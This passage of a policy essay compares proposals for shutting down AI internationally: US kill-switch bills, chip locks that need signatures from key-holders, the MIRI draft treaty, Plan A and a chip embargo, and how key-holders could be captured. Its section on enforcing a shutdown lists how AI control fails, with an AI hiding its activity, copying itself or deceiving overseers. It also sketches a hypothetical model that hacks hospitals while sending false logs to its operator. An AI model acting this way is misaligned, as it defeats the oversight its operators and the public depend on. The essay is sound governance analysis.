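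Christakis argues that Europeans were wrong to see the order as a weapon against them. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and Americans lost them too. He is probably right about the motive, though the partial release on 26 June weakens his case a little, because all the approved organisations were American. Even if the allies were not the target, they had reason to worry, because they had learned that one government could take a tool away from their hospitals and security agencies overnight without telling them why.

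This case comes closer than the H20 to what a key-holder might do, because AI was actually turned off across borders. It suggests that even friendly countries resent a shutdown they have no say in, and that they start looking for substitutes within days. It can't show how they would react to a shutdown by a body they had joined, on evidence they had seen. The order also didn't test a key-holder's hardest task, stopping a powerful state that doesn't want to comply, since Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed the same evening.

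### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

The June order relied on a law written for other purposes. Since the summer, American politicians have proposed rules specifically for shutting AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill whose backers include Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance efforts to create a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a proposal from Representative Tom Kean.

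Hall reports that in September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested mandatory kill switches. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that would need a "keep-alive" message from the authorities every minute. This resembles Buterin's lock, but its much shorter timer would let it react faster. With more than half a million messages a year, a computer would have to send them, and people could decide only when to interrupt them.

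The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The article's headline contains the obvious argument against a purely British switch, that the most powerful systems would still come from the United States. That argument counts against any country acting alone, but it could equally support an international switch.

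American critics mostly ask how a switch would work. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, says the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. CEPA asked similar questions about the June order and also asked how good the evidence was. Commerce publicly settled only the question of who had signed the letter.

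Feldgoise and colleagues show why the scope of a shutdown must depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's account or internet address. If an AI agent has escaped from its developer's systems, different organisations may need to take several broader measures to stop it. Broader measures also do more harm to bystanders. On this view, a single switch for all chips would be far too broad for most incidents, and its holder would need a very good reason to use it.

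Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that stopping an AI system locally is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. But he said companies have little incentive to do it, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Anthropic might well not have withdrawn Fable 5 without the threat of penalties. An outside body would not lose revenue by withholding a signature, though its member governments might.

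### From an order to a shutdown

Even if the law were clear and the right official had signed a justified order, somebody would still have to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. It also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

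Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise. Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
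| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control; a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection, or the legal powers turn out not to apply |
| Cut it off from the electricity grid | The utility or the government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is using computers abroad |

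The last failure has already happened in two recent events, when data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own backup power. The steps can also fail together, because a capable AI could cause several of these failures itself, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

In June 2026 the US government needed only the third step. It knew which company ran the models, and the company controlled every copy and was willing to obey. Colgan and colleagues describe a much harder case, in which a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. For several weeks the AI breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new accounts for itself and extracts payments, while sending its operator false logs. An export control letter to the original developer would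 not stop it, because the developer has no control over the adapted model.

The study covers only American law and only AI that cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against a system that can copy itself faster than officials can find it. They also expect officials to ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, so their conclusion applies to serious but lesser incidents, which are presumably more likely.

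A lock on the chips would avoid some of these failures, since it would work even if a data centre had backup power, its operator refused to cooperate or nobody knew where it was. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the AI might be able to run on chips without a lock. The lock also wouldn't help anyone notice the AI, which goes undetected for weeks in the study's scenario. A key-holder that trusted the firm's false logs would have kept signing every week.

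## AI treaty proposals that leave punishment to states

A treaty could also limit AI without giving an international body the power to stop chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI Futures Project and Belfield have each proposed that inspectors monitor chips and governments punish violations, as they do with nuclear material. The proposed punishments range from a chip embargo to bombing data centres.

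### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, an American research group, fears that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full treaty text that would halt its development, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The draft limits the training of new models by the number of calculations it takes:

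- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about three times as many.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

The draft would require every government to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared, monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. By the draft's calculations, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

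Better algorithms would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 chips today would need only one chip about two and a half years from now. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, and inspectors would interview scientists to check compliance. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

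An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and keep a register of chips. This body would be stronger than the IAEA. It could order a training run to pause, or require an operator to turn chips off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. But these orders would work only if the operator or its government obeyed. The draft mentions chips that the Council could disable remotely, but only as one possible method.

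### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec's tool-by-tool comparison also works for the MIRI draft, which borrows from the IAEA and from other arms control treaties.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart in the MIRI draft | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | A register of chips by place and serial number, updated at least every 90 days | Well for new chips, which come from a few factories; less well for chips already sold |
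| Cameras and seals | Tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic | Partly: they show that chips are working, but give only clues about the work |
| Samples of material | Repeating an operator's declared computing work to see if the results match | Poorly: uranium particles can expose old, undeclared work, but nobody can repeat a computation they don't know about |
| Access to undeclared sites | "Challenge" inspections, at most 20 a year in each country | Access could come within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both approve |
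| Intelligence from governments | The same, plus asylum for whistleblowers | Well, and hidden research would depend on it most |

The draft also borrows from the IAEA's arrangement for Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT. The agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for Taiwan's chip factories.

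The largest gap is in checking what existing models do. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by slowing those connections. They would find it much harder to tell whether a finished model was doing forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could assume that existing models would contribute little to such research, but that assumption is much less safe now. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought there was about an even chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028.

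### Two vetoes and a right to attack

Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of a data centre on its own territory. Each could also stop the Council from disabling its chips. Together they could act quickly against a third country, but the Council would be deadlocked in a dispute between them, as the Security Council is over Iran.

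The draft avoids this problem by letting states act alone. If a member has "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of its rules, it may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military attack. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

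The Council reviews the attack only afterwards. It needs consensus, so an attacker with a seat on the Council could presumably block a finding against itself.

Unlike the IAEA's rules, the draft is clear about what counts as a serious violation. Unauthorised work above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would prevent years of argument about a government's intentions, but it would also treat a company that carelessly exceeded the limits as if it were trying to build superintelligence. That seems too crude when the penalty may be an air strike.

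The rules for leaving are also stricter than the NPT's. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Other states could still attack it if it seemed to be building superintelligence. It is hard to see what, other than force, would make a powerful state give up its chips when it leaves. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or license chips jointly, but leave both out of the treaty text.

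States can threaten sabotage without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that pursues it. Governments would detect, judge and punish such projects by themselves. The MIRI draft adds inspectors and a published list of what would provoke an attack.

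### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), published in July, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is called "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

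The agreement is meant to be "trustless", which sounds like an insult but is a term from cryptography. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that each side should gain from the deal even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two countries would get there in three steps:

1. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, with auditors from both countries in the factories.
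2. They trace existing chips, using sales records and the size and electricity use of large data centres.
3. They put the chips in data centres that each side's auditors can inspect, with equipment that shows what the chips are doing.

The team estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Much of the argument depends on this second estimate, which is shaky. *additional research for plan a* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

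Under Plan A, the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and watch the other's, with no global regulator. If one side cheats, the other can destroy the computing power the cheater has built since the deal. Plan A calls this threat "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group sympathetic to the plan, adds that American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States.

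Under Plan A, each country's key-holder is therefore its main rival, so neither side has to trust a neutral institution. But China could turn off American chips and leave its own running, at least until the United States retaliated. A lock that required the same signatures for everyone would prevent this.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would avoid part of the dispute over who should act first that damaged the Baruch Plan, because the country in the lead would be the first to accept limits.

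### An agency and a chip embargo

Belfield's proposal is closer to the nuclear system and relies less on threats. Governments would regulate their own companies, for example by requiring a risk assessment before the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would check that these national rules met a common standard. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

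The agreement specifies the penalty, so governments would not have to negotiate a new one for each case, though exporting countries would still have to apply it. They are well placed to do so. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

An embargo works slowly, though, because a country that lost its certificate would keep the chips it had and would be affected only as they wore out or became outdated. An embargo also works only on countries that import chips. Nobody could refuse the United States its own chips, and China is building a supply that an embargo would not affect.

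Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI in a joint project and seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. To China, this would look a lot like the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after international controls were in place.

| Step | MIRI draft | Plan A | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
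| Detecting | International and national inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres | National regulators, then the agency |
| Judging | The Council by consensus, or a single state that claims credible evidence | Each government for itself | The agency, by granting or refusing a certificate |
| Deciding on a response | The Council, or a single state | Each government for itself | Mostly settled in advance by the chip agreement |
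| Carrying it out | States, through sanctions, sabotage or force | The rival, by withholding messages or destroying data centres | Exporting states, by refusing to ship chips |

### Days instead of years

Iran's first case took three and a half years to reach the Security Council, and sanctions took another ten months. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders a challenge inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. These deadlines add up to six days, but the draft sets no limit on how long the Council can take to decide. This is a serious omission, because much of the delay over Iran came from the governments judging the case.

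Even six days may be too long. If chips run as fast as the draft assumes, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the illegal limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. That would probably not be a disaster, since Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin. But 100,000 of these chips could finish a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. Inspectors already in the building might notice on the first day. A hidden site would take longer to find, though it would probably have fewer chips and so need more time for the same run.

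Plan A has a harder problem with speed because it holds back software while letting the number of chips grow. It aims to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than people can follow. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030 could then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

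These figures come from multiplying one rough guess by another. Even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the explosion of 2040 would still be over within a week, before the MIRI draft would require an accused state to admit inspectors. Withholding a message might be fast enough if the chips checked for it often and the cheat had not secretly disabled the lock, but deciding to withhold it would take longer.

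### Would the other side go through with it?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centres and chip factories are fairly easy to observe, but objects that Plan A assumes away the political conflicts. Detecting a violation doesn't give anyone the authority or the will to stop it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining at length how two countries can destroy each other's chips but saying almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before that. It quotes a passage in which a Chinese company finds a promising way, in 2031, for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators think it is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten", and Xi Jinping eventually gives in. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a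 regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would accept a better design if somebody had one, but that even without one, openness about research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present. That may be true, but the critic is right that a government would want to know the procedure before it put its economy within a rival's reach. Still, the IAEA has had a written procedure since 1957, and Russia and China did not support measures against Iran in 2026. A procedure would do more to get states to sign the deal than to make them act on a violation.

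Forethought worries most that states would lack the will to punish a violation. Under nuclear deterrence, neither power attacks because the other would strike back. In Plan A, China is supposed to destroy American data centres if the United States cheats, knowing that it would then lose its own. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage the punishment as well as the violation.

The punishment would also leave China further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps in storage, out of its rival's reach, about as much computing power as it had before the deal, and the American store is ten times the size of China's. China would therefore go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. It would go through with the punishment only if its leaders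 feared runaway AI more than American dominance, and they would have to keep that view for a decade or more.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would be a terrible idea because a violation is not as unmistakable as a missile launch. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the warning might be a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, concluding that something dangerous had probably begun.

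Forethought's other suggestion is better. The two countries would first stop adding chips and let software improve slowly, so that if the deal broke down, there would be less computing power for a race. They could build more data centres later, but nobody would want to demolish existing ones. But better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought is not sure which course is safer.

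### Sabotage and war

Scher and colleagues say openly that states might use force. They argue that states would defend themselves against a threat of this size whatever a treaty said, and that stating the conditions for using force makes the deterrent clearer and abuse harder. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

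None of those targets had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the two countries whose violations would matter most, both have them. Neither is likely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an air strike on its territory.

The strikes on Iran are also a mixed precedent, because inspectors lost track of the uranium afterwards. The AI equivalent of the uranium would be the file containing the trained model. Forethought expects a cheat to keep copying its models and methods out of the data centre, so it would still have them if the building were destroyed.

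Plan A puts the data centres in third countries so that a rival can destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. Friedman replies that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries, not just convenient sites, and that such exposed and valuable buildings would tempt states to seize or sabotage them, or to strike first in a false alarm. The arrangement also works less well once a third power catches up. Forethought points out that if Europe had advanced AI and put some of its data centres within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither China nor the United States could stop Europe without the other.

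Someone might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the hypothetical example of China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than the American economy does, and triggering the destruction of both countries' chips to gain a relative advantage.

Plan A gives a country two ways to punish a rival that cheats: withholding the message that keeps the rival's chips running, or bombing. Withholding the message is clearly better, because a country that turned off its rival's chips in a false alarm could turn them on again the next day. The threat of bombing would still be necessary against a cheat that had disabled the locks on its chips, but it should come second.

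### The Manchester Compact

Governments are discussing a much milder agreement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always stay in control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it presides in 2027 over the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

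Disclosure and independent checks would help detect violations, but nothing on the list provides for judging or responding to them, so the compact as announced contains no enforcement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain may therefore agree to the principles before it has a domestic law to enforce them.

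## Who would try to control a key-holder

If states punish violations themselves, as in Plan A or the MIRI draft, anyone who wants to control the punishment has to influence the American or Chinese government. A key-holder would be a smaller target, with a director, a budget, a staff and a key in a safe. Someone could gain influence over it in at least seven ways:

- appointments: helping to choose the people who run it;
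- funding: paying for it, or threatening to stop;
- staff: getting one's own people into useful posts;
- information: feeding it selective evidence, or reading what it collects;
- legal jurisdiction: passing a law or winning a court order that it must obey;
- coercion: threatening the institution or individual officials;
- theft of keys: copying the key or forging its signature.

The EU used its legal jurisdiction over SWIFT in 2012 and 2022, and the United States apparently used coercion in 2018. Governments have used most of the other methods on bodies that could only inspect and report.

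### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments. By January 1999 more than 40 countries were helping, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

The security services that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that UNSCOM's inspectors recorded the services' coded radio traffic in 1996 and 1997 with commercial equipment, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The United States also installed listening equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States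 gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only the intercepts that concerned disarmament, and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that UN resolutions called for such help, and that Iraq was to blame for having the same people guard its weapons and its president.

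That defence does not cover a second operation, which UNSCOM had not requested. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. They hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to US officials whom Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, cites from the *Washington Post*. This had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general all said they had known nothing about it. A White House spokesman would not discuss what UNSCOM had known, but said that everything the United States did was to support its work, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

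An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) alleges that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies while seeking business with Iraq. This allegation is less well supported than the American case, in which officials confirmed part of the story.

Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in 1998, before the revelations, but the revelations made it harder to argue for the inspectors' return. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999.

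The United States wanted the access that UNSCOM's inspectors had, and could benefit from it without changing any of UNSCOM's conclusions. An AI key-holder's inspectors would work in data centres that hold some of the world's most valuable models, so intelligence services would want to recruit them even if their employer could not switch anything off. Buterin's signing bodies, which need not know who runs which chips, might have little worth stealing apart from their keys. But somebody would have to tell them about danger, and intelligence services would be interested in that person or organisation too.

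### The election of Yukiya Amano

In July 2009 the IAEA's Board chose a successor to Mohamed ElBaradei. The director general can't punish anyone, but the Carnegie Endowment (2009), a Washington think tank, noted that governments' support for enforcement depends partly on the director general's reports. Governments therefore have a reason to care who holds the job.

In the 2009 race for IAEA Director General, the United States backed Yukiya Amano of Japan, whose main opponent was Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. The winner needed two-thirds of the votes cast by the Board's 35 members, or 24 if everyone voted. Three ballots in a row ended 23 to 12 in Amano's favor. In a final vote on Amano alone, one of Minty's supporters abstained, according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later obtained. The abstention lowered the threshold to 23, so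 Amano won with the same number of votes as before.

A week later Amano had lunch with American diplomats, who described the conversation in a cable, *IAEA/DG* (US Mission in Vienna, 2009). He credited his election to American, Australian and French support, and twice mentioned the United States' "crucial influence" on Argentina's abstention. He advised the Americans to keep the post of deputy director general for management, because they would never get it back if they gave it up, and offered them a senior job in nuclear security. Russia was insisting on keeping a deputy's post of its own. Japan was preparing a special contribution to the agency, which the Americans called a "dowry". The cable ends by describing the months before Amano took office as a chance to "shape" his thinking.

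The US Mission in Vienna was also watching for lower-level vacancies where it could place "well-qualified Americans in positions of interest", according to its *IAEA STAFFING* (2009). This is normal for a large member state, and other missions were probably doing it too.

The most damaging cable, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009), was sent in October, before Amano had started work. It reports that he told the ambassador he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. The wording is the mission's paraphrase, and the mission had reason to report that its candidate was friendly. In The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran nuclear*, the nuclear expert John Large said that Amano might have told the other powers the same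 thing, and he thought governments scrutinised inspections too closely for Amano to show much bias.

Amano's early record gives some support to this view. Carnegie Endowment (2010) found that he was unwilling to ask Syria for a special inspection because he feared a confrontation, even though the United States had supplied the evidence against Syria. The cables show that a government helped choose a director general and expected him to be sympathetic, but they don't show that he changed a finding.

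Another leaked cable described a senior safeguards official briefing US diplomats after visiting an Iranian nuclear site. When asked, Amano declined to comment on the cable but said that communicating with member states was part of the agency's daily business, according to AFP's *UN atomic chief dodges accusation of leaking info to US* (2010).

Large thought the cables would give Iran another excuse not to cooperate. This kind of exposure would do less harm to whoever controlled an AI key-holder, at least at first, because the chips would stop whether or not anyone believed the reason given.

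### What control is worth

In a simple model for comparing the two kinds of institution, the value of controlling one is the chance that its decision changes the outcome, multiplied by the stake, minus whatever the captor loses. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a state would gain 100 if its rival's AI projects stopped. If governments act on one report in ten, control of a reporting body is worth 10. If a withheld signature always takes effect, control of a key-holder is worth 100, provided the captor can spare its own chips. Under an all-or-nothing shutdown, the captor's chips stop too:

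| What the captor controls | Chance of effect | Stake | Captor's own loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting body | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| A key-holder with selective shutdown | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| An all-or-nothing key-holder; captor has little compute | 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| An all-or-nothing key-holder; captor has a lot of compute | 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

With these figures, an all-or-nothing key-holder is a less attractive target than a reporting body only if the captor would lose more than 90 from a shutdown. A key-holder that can shut down systems selectively is always ten times as attractive as the reporting body.

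The model counts only the value of decisions, so it leaves out the information the United States got from UNSCOM. If the information that inspectors collect is worth 15 to a captor, the reporting body is worth 25 in total. A key-holder with its own inspectors would also be worth 15 more to a captor.

It also leaves out the difficulty of capture, which should be greater for a key-holder because other governments would defend it harder. A reporting body can be cheap to influence. The Carnegie Endowment put the IAEA's verification budget for 2010 at about $179 million, of which the United States paid roughly a quarter, or about $45 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy some 1,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A key-holder that depended on one or two large contributors would be similarly cheap to influence. Cutting the IAEA's budget would mean fewer reports, but cutting a key-holder's could stop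 the world's chips if it could not pay for its next signing session.

### Would a captor stop its own chips?

It is natural to conclude that Buterin's all-or-nothing design removes the motive for capture, since a captor who stopped others' chips would stop its own too. Buterin does not say so outright, and in the essay that proposed the design he warns that in centralised systems "the center is often itself the source of risk".

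Whether it is right depends on how much compute each side has and how much of that is locked. Suppose Country A has 70 units of compute, all locked, and Country B has 20, of which 4 are unlocked. A shutdown would leave A with no working compute and B with 4 units.

B has lost 16 units, or 80% of its compute. But it was 50 units behind A and is now 4 ahead, a change of 54 in its favour. If B cares only about how much AI its own hospitals and companies can use, the shutdown is a severe loss. If it also cares about its position relative to A, it gains overall if it values each unit of relative position at more than 16/54, or about 0.3, of a unit of its own compute. Two governments in an arms race might well value it that highly.

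Finding B's hidden chips would reduce the temptation but not end it. With no unlocked compute, B would lose all 20 units and draw level with A, so it would need to value relative position at 20/50, or 0.4. Even a universal shutdown improves the relative position of whoever is behind. If B kept its 4 hidden units, the simple sum would understate their importance, because B would have the only large AI systems running during the shutdown.

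A would lose its compute and its lead, so it has no competitive reason to stop the chips. This is an advantage of Buterin's design, because the country with the most compute is likely to have the money and diplomats to capture an international body. If each chip were licensed separately, A could stop B's 16 locked units and keep all 70 of its own.

A country with almost no AI chips would lose access to AI services that run in other countries, but it might care less about them than about a payment or a favour. B could therefore try to buy such a country's vote on the board of a signing body instead of capturing the body openly. One changed vote, Argentina's abstention, was enough to decide the IAEA election, though it was not necessarily bought.

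Controlling a signing body also lets a country make threats. Suppose country C, with 1 unit of compute, controls one of the three signing bodies and demands concessions worth 5 from A. If C refuses to sign, A loses 70, so A's expected loss is smaller if it concedes whenever it thinks the chance that C will carry out the threat is more than one in fourteen. C would lose only its 1 unit by carrying out the threat, and nothing if A concedes. C could also make the same demand again the following week.

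Open blackmail of this kind is unlikely, because A could respond with sanctions or force, or start making chips without locks. But C could say it was worried about safety and needed more time before signing. Because the risks of advanced AI are hard to judge, nobody could easily prove C was lying, whereas a false accusation about uranium is easier to check.

### Keeping the chips running

A captor might also want a key-holder to keep signing when it should stop. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. A few companies each have a great deal at stake in a rule, so they hire lobbyists and offer officials jobs, while each member of the public has little at stake and rarely follows the issue. A pause on AI fits this pattern closely, because a handful of companies would lose enormous revenue at once, while everyone else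 would share a reduction in risk that they could not see.

Some of the companies' employees do not want the chips to run whatever happens. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*). But supporting such a framework in general is much easier than accepting a shutdown when a company is about to release a model.

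Some of the people who would press a key-holder to sign would sincerely believe they were making the world safer. They might, for example, support letting a careful company race ahead, a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander defends and Buterin opposes. Buterin says that in practice this amounts to openly racing for dominance. A company following such a plan would have a principled reason to resist a shutdown, as well as a commercial one.

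The IAEA has also faced pressure to do less. In 2010 the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted the agency to scale back its ambitions for verification and concentrate on technical help. The movement had a majority in the General Conference and hoped to change the rules to get one on the Board. Iran had considerable influence in the movement's Vienna branch, partly because it understood nuclear matters better than most other members and came to meetings well prepared. Iran's influence does not fully explain the pressure, since some of these countries had fair complaints about how the agency spent its money. But Iran was under investigation and stood to benefit from a less ambitious inspectorate.

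Captors who want the chips to run are probably the greater danger, because the states and companies with the most compute have the most to lose from a pause and the most money to prevent one. They would also be harder to catch. Everyone would know within a week if a captured body stopped the chips without a good reason, but if it signs when it shouldn't, the chips keep running as usual. The captor may need only one such signature. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule protects well against this only if the three bodies are independent.

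### Safeguards and their gaps

Splitting the key among several bodies is the best protection against theft. A thief who copies one of three keys cannot use it alone, and even a thief with all three can only keep chips running, because stopping them requires blocking a signature. Someone who wants to shut the chips down would do better to destroy a key or keep its holders from meeting.

An attacker might first target the key-holders' computers and identities. MPR News' *Cables divulged by WikiLeaks reveal sensitive diplomacy* (2010) relays a report that a memo asked American diplomats to collect UN officials' internet passwords and credit card numbers, as well as DNA and iris scans of people who interested the United States. Credentials of this kind could help an attacker get past a key-holder's security, and private details could be used to blackmail an official. Splitting the key among several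 bodies does little to prevent coercion if one government can threaten people at all of them.

Splitting the key also requires that nobody can forge a signature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December 2026 US agencies and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Existing locks would be difficult to update. According to Ansari, the embedded off-switch design checks signatures with an older, elliptic-curve method and stores the public keys in permanent memory on the chip. Anyone who learned to forge those signatures could forge all three at once, and every chip already in use would accept them. A lock would therefore need a post-quantum method from the start, or a safe way to change methods later.

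Different groups could appoint the heads of the signing bodies, for example a regional organisation for one and national science academies for another. Anyone trying to control the bodies would then have to win several elections with different voters. Secret ballots would also help, because a buyer can't be sure of getting the votes it has paid for. After the IAEA election, Japan could identify only 10 of the 12 countries that had voted for Minty in the head-to-head ballots, and it never found out which two supporters had deserted Amano. But secrecy also stops citizens from learning how their government voted. Varying who appoints the heads doesn't prevent someone from gaining control through a body's funding or junior staff, and it can't stop the country where a body has its offices from passing a law against it.

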